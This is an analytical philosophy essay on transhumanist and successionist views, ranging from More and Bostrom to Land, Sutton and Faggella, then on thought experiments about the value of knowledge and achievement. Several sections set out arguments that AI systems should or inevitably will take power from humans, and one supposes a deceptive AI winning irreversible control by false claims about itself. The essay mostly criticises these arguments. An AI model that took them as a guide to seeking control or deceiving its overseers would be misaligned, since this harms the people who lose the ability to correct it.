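The philosopher Max More recalls in *The Overhuman in the Transhuman* (2010) that he introduced the word "transhumanism" in 1990 and only later discovered that the biologist Julian Huxley had used it before him. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats his definition of the word, which covers philosophies that seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology. He called his own version extropianism, after "extropy", his term for the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement.

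More's revisions to his statement of extropian principles make his attitude to power clearer. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1992) calls for more intelligence, wisdom and "personal power". By 1995 he had replaced "personal power" with "effectiveness", which is easier to read as ability than as control over other people. In 1998 he changed the name of the principle "Boundless Expansion" to "Perpetual Progress". A mailing-list message headed *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, apparently by More, explains that the old name had made many people think of growth for its own sake, as if extropians wanted to pave over the universe.

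More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, calls humanity a transitory stage in the development of intelligence, but he wants existing people to become posthuman rather than be replaced. He tells extropians to concentrate on improving themselves and to influence others only by example and argument. They "seek neither to rule nor to be ruled", prefer trade to domination, and reject central control by self-proclaimed experts, which would rule out Bernal's government of scientists.

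It is less clear whether More values excellence apart from welfare. He prefers challenge to comfort and wants intelligence to increase without end. But he also says his values centre on human well-being, and he describes technology as a means to better lives and laws as means to happiness and progress. He doesn't have to choose between excellence and welfare because he expects people to enjoy their lives more as they learn and grow.

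Max More doesn't count anyone's excellence for more than anyone else's, so his principles aren't elitist. In the 2003 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces as *The Principles of Extropy*, he even writes of progress for organisations and the whole species as well as for individuals. But he promises less capable people mainly freedom from coercion. He describes benevolence as a disposition to be helpful, not an obligation to sacrifice one's own interests.

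Suppose a treatment doubles people's working memory but costs more than most of them earn in ten years. Under More's principles, nobody may force the treatment on anyone or stop anyone from buying it, and nobody has a duty to pay for those who can't afford it. He thought new technology and resources from space could remove such scarcity, but he doesn't say what the poor could claim if the scarcity lasted.

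### Bostrom's conditions

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, paid much more attention to who would benefit. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), he says that the core value of transhumanism is having the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of living. By posthumans he means beings with vastly greater capacities than people have now. He argues that chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions or philosophy, and that humans may be equally unable to imagine some of the best ways to live. He wonders what Beethoven and Goethe might have become if they were still alive and healthy, though he admits they might have turned rigid and grumpy. Nietzsche also admired both men, but Bostrom doesn't ask anyone to make sacrifices for them.

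Bostrom also makes the value of posthuman lives depend on what people would want. He uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that a person's values are whatever she would want herself to want if she knew fully what it was like and thought about it as clearly as she could. So a posthuman's grasp of mathematics may be a value for someone who finds mathematics dull today, but only if she would want to want it once she knew what it was like. This makes Bostrom's position closer to welfarism than to perfectionism. He concludes that transhumanists needn't favour posthumans over humans, because becoming posthuman may be a way for humans to realise ideals they already have.

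Bostrom then sets out three conditions for the project. The most important is global security, above all avoiding any catastrophe that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The others are technological progress and wide access. Wide access means that ideally everybody should have the chance to become posthuman, and Bostrom says it would be "sub-optimal" if only a tiny elite could.

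Bostrom's term "sub-optimal" is mild for a permanent division of humanity, and his reasons for wide access vary in strength. Fairness, solidarity and the relief of suffering would apply even to someone certain of her own place in the elite. But his other reasons, winning support for transhumanism and improving the reader's own chances, would no longer matter once the elite had what it wanted. He also treats wide access as a reason to hurry, because 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman. But he calls global security nonnegotiable, so it has to come first when haste would endanger it.

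Bostrom makes his strongest statement about the less capable in a thought experiment. He imagines that someone could painlessly kill all six billion people then alive and replace them with six billion very similar new people. He says that we should strongly resist this, because "Human beings are not disposable", and that for analogous reasons posthumans should not replace the existing population. The analogy is imperfect because the new people in his example are no better than the old ones. An advocate of succession could agree with him about the example and still think that much better replacements would justify the loss. Bostrom's principle rules this out, but the example doesn't show that the principle is right.

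Bostrom wants people to be free to refuse enhancement, and he cares about the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals and artificial minds. But he allows that we may prefer future generations to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile. Acting on that preference would change who is born, which is very different from killing people or taking power from them.

### The posthuman and Nietzsche's overhuman

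In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) denies that transhumanists owe much to Nietzsche. If they had taken their ideal from him, they might also have adopted his ranking of people. Bostrom finds only "surface-level similarities", since Nietzsche was thinking of personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals, not of technology. He considers transhumanism at least as close to the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, because it emphasises individual liberty and the welfare of all humans and other sentient beings.

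The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner disagreed, arguing in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism* (2009) that the similarities are fundamental. Nietzsche and the transhumanists both regard human nature as unfinished, expect values to change, respect science and admire people who keep developing many sides of themselves. He adds that anyone who wants power has a reason to enhance her abilities. Sorgner thinks Nietzsche's overhuman is a new species that could evolve once there were enough higher humans. He admits that this differs from Bostrom's posthuman, which existing individuals might become without losing their identity. It is closer to the view of the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who saw today's "transhumans" as a link to a later posthuman era.

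Sorgner was comparing ideas, and *Nietzsche and European Posthumanisms* (Blackford 2010) notes that he didn't claim recent transhumanists had knowingly drawn on Nietzsche. More, however, said that he himself had. His 1990 essay on transhumanism quotes Zarathustra's demand that people overcome what they are, and he says that Nietzsche also influenced his principle of self-transformation. His account has independent support from The Observer (1995), which listed Nietzsche among the extropians' influences, along with the novelist Ayn Rand and the economist Friedrich Hayek. But Nietzsche may not have been the main influence, since the long reading list at the end of the 1998 principles includes Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* among the first ten books and nothing by Nietzsche.

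More says he borrowed selectively from Nietzsche. He rejects the eternal recurrence, the thought of living the same life over and over, because it leaves no room for progress. He also thinks transhumanists can choose between a utilitarian morality, which gives them a duty to help everyone rise, and a Nietzschean one, which gives them no obligation to "the masses". A Nietzschean transhumanist may still help others out of an overflowing sense of strength or well-being. More adds that such a person will often have practical reasons to help, because one person's gain need not be another's loss.

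More's Nietzschean is milder than Nietzsche, since he doesn't treat the many as instruments. But the many would be unwise to rely on his help, which depends on whether he feels generous and whether they are useful to him. Both could change if he became much more capable than they are.

Michael Hauskeller (2010) agrees with Bostrom. In *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, he points out that transhumanists want to make people's lives longer and happier, while Nietzsche despised attempts to improve humanity and mocked the promise of immortality to "every Peter and Paul". Nietzsche's example of an overhuman was the ruthless Renaissance prince Cesare Borgia, and few transhumanists hope that posthumans will resemble him. Hauskeller also doubts that the overhuman is a future species, arguing that such a person can exist only as an exception, set apart from other people. On that reading,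 wide access to overhuman status would be impossible, because a whole population of overhumans would have no one to stand apart from.

In his reply, *Beyond Humanism*, Sorgner (2010) defends the evolutionary reading by citing several notebook entries and Zarathustra's description of humans as a link between animals and the overhuman. He argues that genetic enhancement is like education because in both cases parents make choices for a child who can't yet choose, and the results may or may not be reversible. Nietzsche wanted education to produce the overhuman, so Sorgner infers that he would probably have welcomed genetic technology too. This inference is questionable because Nietzsche valued hardship and self-discipline, and a child gets neither from a change to her genes.

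Sorgner's remarks on politics matter more for the less capable. He concedes that Nietzsche's vision leads to a two-class society, but thinks an overly libertarian transhumanism could lead to much the same result, because only some parents could buy better genes for their children. He recommends that societies prioritize freedom from interference, but shift towards equality whenever a serious division threatens.

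Sorgner also worries about imposing one ideal on everyone. Bostrom praised the well-rounded person of the Renaissance, and Sorgner asks what that ideal would mean for two deaf women who choose a deaf sperm donor because they want a deaf child. If a state held that this ideal was valid for everyone, it would have a reason to stop them. An equal-weight perfectionist would face the same problem, since she may want everyone to hear music even though she doesn't think musicians matter more than other people.

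In her doctoral thesis on transhumanism, the historian Elise Bohan concluded that most of this dispute is unwarranted because the two sides can be reconciled. More's testimony does settle that Nietzsche influenced an important part of the movement. More took from him the idea of self-overcoming, which anyone can practise, and a freedom from obligation to the masses, but not the view that the many exist for the sake of the few.

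### Nick Land and intelligence as its own end

The British philosopher Nick Land goes much further than More or Bostrom, because he doesn't think intelligence has to serve humans. He developed this view on his blog *Xenosystems*, which later became a book. Jessica Taylor's *Book Review* (2024) explains its main arguments. Taylor used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe.

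Land says intelligence produces "local extropy", using More's word for order and information. He believes modern capitalism reverses means and ends. People build machines and companies to satisfy human needs, but the most successful ones put their resources into building better machines and companies, until the growth of the whole system becomes its purpose. Land approves of this reversal. He writes that "the organization of society to meet human needs is a degraded perversion", and calls the alternative a defence of stupidity.

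Land calls his politics Social Darwinist. He argues that everything valuable came from natural selection, through an enormous amount of killing, and that any relief from that pressure leads to decline. In one post he notes that cities attract talented people who then have few children, and considers turning the human species into "robotized capital" as the hard-core capitalist response. Land likes to shock his readers, so it is hard to tell how literally he means this. But nothing in his theory would protect people who fell behind, which could eventually include everyone.

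Land's main target is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine could, for instance, want nothing but paperclips. Land's argument against it has roughly this form:

1. Whatever an advanced agent wants, it has reasons to protect itself, gather resources and become more intelligent.
2. Nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating one of these useful drives.
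3. An agent that pursues its own intelligence without limit will defeat any agent that holds back for the sake of something else.
4. So the growth of intelligence is the only goal that will last, and it is pointless to look for a higher one.

The first step is widely accepted, including by Bostrom, but needing something to pursue a goal doesn't make it the goal. A mathematician may need a salary to work on her proof without working for the salary. The second step is about where goals came from. Parental love may exist because it helped genes to spread, but parents love their children and not their genes. The third step assumes that competition never stops, but a strong enough government or alliance might restrain it.

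Even if all of these steps were true, they would not show that the growth of intelligence is good. Land would also need a principle about value, as Schacht did for power. If the most ruthless agents are going to win, that could be a reason to prevent the contest.

Taylor thinks Land is partly right. People's values change as they think about them, so she considers it a mistake to demand that intelligence always serve the values people already have. This is a good argument for reflection, but the values someone reaches by reflecting may well include the welfare of other people. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani argues more harshly that a position like Land's allows no reasons to count against it. If Land dismisses every human objection as the special pleading of apes, no human could ever show him he was wrong.

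### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

In 2022, two writers using the names Beff Jezos and Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. "E/acc" stands for effective accelerationism, a movement to advance technology, and AI in particular, as fast as possible. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

The *Notes* begin with a theory from physics that matter tends to organise itself into structures that are better at capturing and using energy, such as living things. They conclude that the universe favours larger and more intelligent civilisations, and they urge people to go along with this tendency. They show no special loyalty to biological life, but they do want consciousness to survive and spread. They value the growth of a whole civilisation, whatever kinds of beings belong to it, and don't promise a place in it to beings who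 contribute little.

The authors need a further principle for the same reason Land does. A forest fire also uses up energy very quickly, but it is no better than the forest. If they reply that intelligence and consciousness are worth more than fire, they are relying on a value judgement that doesn't come from thermodynamics.

The investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He lists Nietzsche, Land, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among the movement's "patron saints". He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but reverses its meaning, insisting that the machine works for human beings. Most of his arguments are about welfare. He says that markets lift people out of poverty, that new technology makes goods cheaper, and that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus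 that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create.

Other parts of the manifesto are about excellence. Andreessen praises ambition, strength and greatness, and he names Nietzsche's "last man" as an enemy. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the last man has given up every difficult aim for health, warmth and small pleasures, and believes he has invented happiness. Zarathustra describes him to a crowd as a warning, but the crowd asks to be made like him. Andreessen uses the figure to criticize people who prefer safety and comfort to building things. He also objects that a universal basic income would turn people into zoo animals, an image close to Bernal's.

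This combination is unstable because, if technology makes everything cheap and machines do most of the work, ordinary people could have the comfortable, undemanding lives that Andreessen despises. Sorosina (2022) makes a similar charge against transhumanism as a whole, calling the transhuman "only the contemporary face of the last man".

Andreessen wants everyone to be productive and proud. He doesn't say that the excellence of the best counts for more, and he isn't a successionist. But he says little about people whom machines can outperform at everything they have to offer, and they would most need the income he wants to deny them.

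### Richard Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton helped create reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by rewarding them for success, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he said people should prepare for succession by AI systems rather than resist it. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called intelligent machines our "mind children" and thought we should give them every advantage, then bow out when we could no longer contribute.

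Sutton gave a fuller argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government or other body speaks for the whole of humanity, so people won't agree on how to run the world. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI systems or to humans enhanced by AI.

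The last premise is doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people in a country rarely run it. It is more plausible when the difference in intelligence is as great as that between humans and chimpanzees. But the argument is a prediction, and people can regret what they believe is inevitable, as most people regret death. To argue that succession is welcome, Sutton has to add a value judgement. He suggests that we can choose to regard AI systems as our offspring and take pride in their achievements.

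The comparison with children is not enough to support his conclusion. Parents are often glad when their children surpass them, but they don't normally think that greater ability gives a child the right to take their home or end their lives. Their pride is also part of a relationship in which each side usually cares about the other, and a brilliant machine with no concern for people would be more like a stranger than a child.

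Sutton values intelligence and what it can achieve, and he looks forward to greater intelligence whoever has it. He doesn't call for anyone to harm humans, and when he speaks of AI systems as partners or descendants, he seems to expect a peaceful transition. Moravec's advice to bow out is harder to interpret, because he doesn't say what should happen to people who refuse.

### Faggella's worthy successor

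Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, has written the most explicit account of what a successor should be like. *A Worthy Successor* defines one as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, control the government and determine the future of life. A machine that killed everyone and then made paperclips forever would not meet this standard, and Faggella would consider it a disaster, as anyone else would.

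Faggella gives two main requirements for a successor. It must be sentient, preferably with experiences much richer than ours, because a universe full of machines that felt nothing would have lost something essential. It must also keep expanding what he calls *potentia*, the whole range of powers with which living things survive, explore and create. He takes the word from Spinoza, who drew egalitarian conclusions from the idea, but uses it to explain why posthumans could matter more than we do.

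The two requirements can conflict. One AI system might be far more inventive than any human but have only faint experiences, while another might be blissfully happy but never discover anything. If sentience matters most, Faggella's view resembles a form of utilitarianism in which AI systems replace humans because they can enjoy more welfare. If capability matters most, it is a perfectionist theory in which sentience is only a minimum requirement. He wants both but gives no rule for trading one against the other.

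Faggella would like humans to do well under a successor, but he thinks it could be worthy even if humans did not survive. He thinks humanity should not expect to remain in charge forever, any more than an earlier species should have. This makes him a successionist with an elitist view of which beings count, but not an accelerationist. In 2025 he told Wired that he was not campaigning for the destruction of humanity, and that if anything he wanted AI progress to slow down so people could make sure it was going in the right direction.

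Slowing down would help only if people could recognise a worthy successor. They would have to judge a mind whose best qualities they might be unable to understand, a difficulty Bostrom described with his comparison to chimpanzees. A deceptive system could claim to have rich experiences and noble purposes. If people handed over power because they wrongly believed such claims, they could not take it back.

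### Succession and handover

In October 2026, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that critics often confuse two ideas. He defines true successionism as the view that AI systems should take over even if they kill humans or override their interests, and he considers it very bad. He uses "handoverism" for the view that humans should put their own interests first, but that AI systems in control may serve those interests well. He finds this view plausible.

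Three of his proposals show how a handover might work:

- **AI soldiers loyal to democracy.** Would-be dictators now need soldiers and workers who will obey them. If machines replace both, anyone who commands the machines can seize power. Alexander suggests giving military AI systems a commitment to democracy itself, so that they would refuse to take part in a coup whoever ordered it.
- **An AI president.** Voters could elect an AI system that was wiser and more honest than any human candidate and wanted nothing for itself.
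- **An AI representative for each citizen.** Each system would learn one person's political views and spend thousands of hours negotiating with the others. The citizen could overrule it at any time.

Someone could support any of these proposals without thinking that AI systems matter more than people, or that intelligence is good in itself. Alexander compares government to rubbish collection, a service that people should be free to automate if machines do it better. He would presumably want the machines to give power back if they served people badly. Faggella's successor, in contrast, would deserve power because of its own qualities.

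The two ideas are distinct in theory but could be hard to tell apart in practice, because both put AI systems in control and a successionist who wanted public support would have good reason to talk like a handoverist. The proposals also differ in how easily people could reverse them. Citizens could overrule a personal representative as soon as it made a mistake, but they might never be able to overrule an army. Alexander admits that entrusting an army's loyalty to AI soldiers would be more final than relying on human ones.

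A humanist can reject succession for the reason Bostrom gave, that people are not disposable. Handover needs a different argument, because it is supposed to benefit people. Mill gave one in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a perfectly good despot who managed everyone's affairs, and asked what sort of people could develop under him. He thought they would become passive, because people develop their minds partly by taking responsibility for shared affairs. This perfectionist objection concerns the development of ordinary citizens, not of a gifted few.

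Alexander's proposals answer Mill's objection to different degrees. An AI president would leave voters with about as much to do as they have now. A personal representative could make citizens lazier, or could help them think through questions they would otherwise ignore. Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection is incomplete, because some people become better by governing themselves, while nobody does by collecting her own rubbish. But if human rulers cause wars and poverty that an AI system would prevent, a humanist has to say how many deaths she would accept to keep self-government.

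### How common these views are

These documents show what their authors were willing to publish, but not how many people agree. Manifestos attract attention by being bold, and someone who puts "e/acc" after her name online may believe that humans should let machines replace them, or may simply dislike regulation. Andreessen's list of patron saints doesn't commit him to everything they wrote, as his disagreement with Land shows.

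Press reports have the same weakness. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a group of "Cheerful Apocalyptics" who are untroubled by the thought of AI replacing humanity, but its interviews with the best-known members couldn't show how large the group was. The evidence about private opinion is mostly second-hand. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalled hearing Larry Page, a founder of Google, defend digital life at a party as the next step in cosmic evolution and accuse Elon Musk of being "speciesist".

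The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Vox in 2025 about a lunch in Palo Alto where young AI scientists said that having human babies was unethical, because parents commit to their children rather than to future AI. Lanier suspected that one of the men, whose partner wanted a child, was mainly looking for an excuse to put it off.

AI researchers' silence about successionism isn't good evidence that they support it or reject it. An engineer who hopes that AI will replace humanity has reasons not to tell her employer or the public, and one who finds the idea absurd may never think to mention it. Finding out how common successionism is would require an anonymous survey of a representative sample of AI researchers. The survey would also need separate questions for Alexander's two ideas, since a researcher who would vote for an AI president might be horrified by an AI system that ruled against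 human interests.

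## Thought experiments about knowledge and achievement

The arguments that tried to derive the value of power from facts about life or physics all needed a further principle about value. Philosophers who want to show that knowledge or achievement is good in itself usually start from imagined cases instead. They describe two lives or worlds with the same pleasure and satisfied desires but different amounts of excellence, and ask which is better. If the one with more excellence seems better, pleasure and satisfied desires can't account for the difference.

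Thought experiments about the value of knowledge and achievement resemble controlled experiments and can go wrong in similar ways. The cases they compare usually differ in more than one respect. Readers may also fail to imagine the cases as described. Someone who reads that an ignorant society is just as happy as a learned one may still picture the ignorant society as dirty and frightened.

### Ross's two worlds

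The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross gave the simplest case in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagined two states of the universe with equal virtue and equal pleasure, and with the same share of the pleasure going to virtuous people. People in one state understand the nature and laws of the universe far better than people in the other. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the state with greater understanding was better.

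Ross compares whole universes with equal total happiness, so later benefits can't explain why the knowledge is valuable. If astronomy makes voyages safer, the sailors' extra happiness is already included in the total. Later benefits are harder to rule out with a single mathematician, because a proof that seems useless might turn out to be useful a century later.

But Ross didn't make people's desires equal. Most people are curious, so the ignorant universe presumably contains many more frustrated desires. Someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants would therefore also prefer the learned universe. We can remove this difference by supposing that nobody in either universe cares how it works. The learned people then seem like students who crammed for an exam they never wanted to take, and their advantage is much less obvious.

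According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross thought that knowledge as a mere condition of the intellect was no better than pleasure. He ranked it above pleasure only when it partly fulfilled a desire for knowledge, or curiosity, which he considered virtuous.

Ross also doesn't say whether the ignorant people have false beliefs or no beliefs at all. If they all think the stars are holes in a tent, we may simply dislike so many people being wrong. Someone can think error is bad without thinking that every new truth makes the world better.

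Even if Ross is right, his case only shows that knowledge can decide between options that are otherwise equally good. The directors of the charitable fund have to weigh a proof against the pain of several thousand patients, and Ross doesn't say how much knowledge it takes to outweigh a given amount of pain.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give a person any experiences she wanted. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she is really writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her next experiences from a large library. Other people can use the machine too, so nobody needs her to stay out. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that something besides experience matters to us.

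Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had spent years in a tank was brave or kind. Finally, the machine limits us to a reality that people have made.

Nozick then imagined other machines that might supply what was missing. A transformation machine could make the user as brave or witty as she liked, but he thought nobody would use it and then enter the experience machine. A result machine could produce any result she would have produced herself. If the mathematician presses a button and the result machine publishes her proof, the world has the proof, but she has done nothing difficult. Anyone who still feels she has lost something must value her work as well as its product.

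When Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989, he explained that he was asking whether a lifetime in it could be as good as any life, not whether it was better than a life of torture or whether a short visit might be fun. He also gave an example that needs no machine. Few parents would want their children to be happy only because they were deceived, never discovering that critics laughed at their art, their partners were unfaithful and their own children detested them.

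Nozick designed the experience machine to isolate the question of whether only our internal feelings matter. It does this quite well, because life in the machine can feel as good as any life outside. But refusing to plug in doesn't show what else matters, since the machine takes away achievement, friendship and free choice together. Some people who refuse may care much more about losing their families than about losing contact with reality. The machine may not even take away all knowledge. If a mathematician can still think for herself inside, she could find a real proof and be wrong only about where she was.

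A desire theory of welfare also gives people a reason to refuse to plug into the experience machine. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by seeming to write one. Nozick replied that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that this is why we desire it. He may be right, but almost everyone who refuses already has that desire, so their refusal doesn't show whether he is. A better test would use someone who didn't care about reality at all, but our judgements about her are less certain. People may also refuse because they are attached to the lives they have, and surveys can test this.

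In *Oysters and Experience Machines*, Richard Kraut (2017) rejects Nozick's main conclusion and holds that welfare consists entirely of experiences, but that pleasure is only one of the things that make an experience good. Someone who goes to hear a new orchestra would be disappointed to get the pleasure of the concert without the sound. Kraut can therefore deny that pleasure is the only good without counting contact with reality as a separate part of welfare.

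Kraut supports his view with Aristotle's remark that nobody would envy a virtuous person who slept his whole life. He thinks the same is true of knowledge. The mathematician still knows her proof while asleep, but it's hard to see what the knowledge adds to her life if she never wakes up.

### The oyster

The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of rich human life with the life of an oyster-like creature that has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. Kraut reports that McTaggart accepted that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough, and eventually a million times better.

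Roger Crisp (1997) uses a similar case against Jeremy Bentham's view that the value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. The first is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and die at 77. The second is the life of an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes but whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath.

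Suppose Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and an oyster's contains 1. Over his 77 years Haydn accumulates 77,000 units, so the oyster overtakes him after 77,000 years. If its pleasure were a thousand times fainter, it would need a thousand times as long. Bentham has to recommend the oyster's life once it has lived long enough, but many people would choose Haydn's however long the oyster lived.

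Crisp's thought experiment about Haydn and the oyster tests whether enough of a small good can outweigh a great one. It doesn't isolate excellence, because Haydn is also cheerful, popular and fond of field sports. It is also hard to judge because nobody has a clear idea of what 77,000 years would be like. Crisp stipulates that the oyster's enjoyment never fades, but a reader who imagines being the oyster will probably imagine being bored.

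As Crisp points out, many theories that value things other than pleasure face the same difficulty. If a perfectionist gives every piece of knowledge the same value, an immortal pupil who learned one telephone number a year would eventually have a better life than Newton. Perfectionists, like Bentham, therefore need an account of how goods add up.

Kraut describes four ways to avoid preferring the oyster:

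- **No lasting self.** The oyster has no idea of itself as something that endures, so its pleasures don't add up to an ever better life.
- **A limit.** Its pleasures make its life better for a while, but then stop being good for it.
- **Shrinking value.** Each further period adds less than the one before. If the first year is worth 1 and every later year is worth half as much as the previous year, the total never reaches 2.
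- **Higher goods.** Enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one, just as a student can't make up for a shortage of A papers by writing more C papers.

Kraut prefers the last answer, which is a form of lexical priority. He says it needs no explanation because our experience of both kinds of good makes it self-evident. This won't satisfy anyone who agrees with McTaggart, since people who have enjoyed both music and warm baths can still disagree about whether enough baths could outweigh the music.

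John Stuart Mill gave a similar answer, as Crisp reads him. Mill thought some pleasures were so valuable that people who knew both kinds wouldn't give them up for any quantity of the others. On this view, Haydn's pleasure in conducting at his own degree ceremony in Oxford could be worth more than all the pleasure the oyster will ever feel. Ben Saunders, in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility*, denies that Mill was committed to such an absolute ranking. He thinks Mill allowed people to trade quality against quantity, as they do when they buy wine, and could still answer both the oyster and the experience machine thought experiments.

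On either reading, someone who values only pleasure can choose Haydn's life because its pleasures are better, without thinking that the symphonies are good in themselves.

### The man who counts grass

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls defines a person's good as successfully carrying out a rational plan of life, so he accepts that counting grass is good for the man if the man enjoys nothing else and cannot change.

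Many readers find this hard to believe. The man wants to count grass, enjoys it and has plenty of grass, but his life still seems to lack something. His case is a better test of the value of excellence than the oyster's, because it doesn't depend on enormous numbers or on a creature with hardly any mind.

But the man who counts grass may make us uneasy for other reasons. Rawls suggests that if we met him, we would suspect that he had acquired an aversion to people early in life and was counting grass to avoid them. A reader who suspects this may be pitying a lonely man rather than judging his hobby. We may also mind that he is wasting a rare talent he doesn't care about. If counting grass were the most difficult thing he could do, fewer people would think he was living badly.

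Rawls uses his Aristotelian Principle to explain why the grass counter seems so odd. The principle says that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts will generally prefer chess. Rawls offers this as a fact about human psychology and says that even a correct evolutionary explanation wouldn't justify it. If the principle is true, we have good reason to associate skilled activities with happy lives, and we may still do so even after Rawls tells us that the grass counter is happy.

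### Hurka's measure of knowledge

A man who spends a summer counting blades of grass in a park learns thousands of facts that nobody else knows. A perfectionist who thinks that Newton's knowledge was more valuable needs a way to measure the value of knowledge other than counting truths.

In a 1993 book, Hurka proposed a measure much like his scoring system for goals. A belief gains value from the number of further beliefs it explains. In a simplified case, a physicist knows one principle that explains three laws, and each law explains four facts. Each belief earns one point, plus one for every belief below it:

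- The principle has fifteen beliefs below it, so it scores 16.
- Each law has four facts below it and scores 5, which makes 15 for the three laws.
- The twelve facts score 1 each, which makes 12.

The total is 16 + 15 + 12 = 43. Sixteen unconnected facts, such as the number of blades in sixteen squares of grass, score only 16. If the principle explained fifteen facts without any laws in between, the total would be 31. The total therefore rises with the layers of explanation as well as the number of things a person can explain.

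This fits the common view that it is better to know why the planets move as they do than to memorise their positions. But the physicist could raise her score without learning anything. If she restates her principle in other words and puts the restatement between the original and the three laws, the restatement scores 16, the original's score rises to 17, and her total rises from 43 to 60. Hurka could count only genuine explanations, but then somebody has to decide which explanations are genuine before adding up the scores.

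A student who memorised all sixteen beliefs, and accepted on her teacher's word that each one explains those below it, would also score the full 43, although she couldn't apply the principle to a new case or say what would change if one of the laws were false.

Like the scoring system for goals, the measure ignores subject matter, so a well-organised theory of a card game could score as highly as one of a disease. Some perfectionists may welcome this, since pure mathematics has no obvious practical importance either. Anyone who thinks some subjects are deeper than others will want the score to reflect that too.

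*The Measure of Knowledge* replaces counting with similarity. Roughly, a person knows more if her picture of the world is more like the world itself. On this view, another number from the park improves her picture very little. This would help explain why truth can be the aim of inquiry even though nobody wants to collect trivial truths. But it relies on judgements about which similarities matter, and those may be as hard to defend as judgements about what counts as an explanation.

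### Why difficulty might be good

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The competence requirement excludes luck. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) illustrates this with a lottery winner, who bought a ticket and got a very unlikely result, but not through skill.

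Bradford doesn't think knowledge is an achievement. If it were, knowledge would require itself, because achievement requires competence and competence requires knowledge. A person can also have one of these goods without much of the other. Someone with an excellent teacher may come to understand a deep theory quite easily, and a climber can reach a summit while learning little beyond the route.

In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argues that achievements are valuable because they are difficult, and that their products, such as a cure for cancer or a work of art, can't account for all of their value. Running a marathon is an achievement, for example, even though the runner could have covered the same distance by bus.

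Bradford acknowledges that calling difficulty good in itself sounds strange, because people usually try to avoid it. Her answer is perfectionist. She regards the will as a characteristic human capacity and holds that exercising it is good in itself. Difficult tasks exercise the will, so difficulty is good in itself too. This is close to Reginster's account of Nietzsche, in which people want resistance to overcome, but Bradford's theory doesn't require everyone to want it.

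The grass counter can make his hobby more difficult by starting again whenever he sneezes. If difficulty is always good, doing so improves his life in at least one respect. Many people would say it only makes his life more tiresome. They might accept that difficulty makes a worthwhile project more valuable, but not that it can make a pointless one valuable. But mountaineers often choose a harder route when an easier one leads to the same summit, and other climbers admire them for it. Bradford's theory explains this admiration better than a theory that counts only results.

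Whether valuing achievement favours the gifted depends partly on how we define difficulty, even before we choose a rule for combining different lives. If we measure difficulty by the effort of the person doing the task, achievement is spread widely, and a child who struggles for months with long division may achieve more than a prodigy who quickly solves a famous problem. The prodigy achieves far more if difficulty depends instead on the effort most other people would need, and most achievement then goes to the talented.

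### Other explanations of the judgements

A welfarist with an objective list theory can accept nearly everything people say about these cases. She can say that the grass counter would be better off with a more worthwhile interest, and that parents want their children to have real friends for the children's own sake. Some perfectionists would agree with her, since *Prudential Perfectionism* treats perfectionism as a theory of what is good for a person. She can even accept Ross's verdict by saying that the learned universe is better because its people are better off.

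To test whether excellence has value apart from welfare, we need an example of excellence that benefits nobody. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* describes an academic's "zombie" double, a being that goes to the office and writes papers but has no experiences. Its work might be useful to other people, but nothing that happens to it seems to make its life better or worse for it. Suppose it writes a great proof that nobody ever reads. If the universe seems better for containing this proof, excellence has value apart from welfare. Many people will see no improvement, and Faggella's requirement that a worthy successor be sentient suggests he would sympathise with them.

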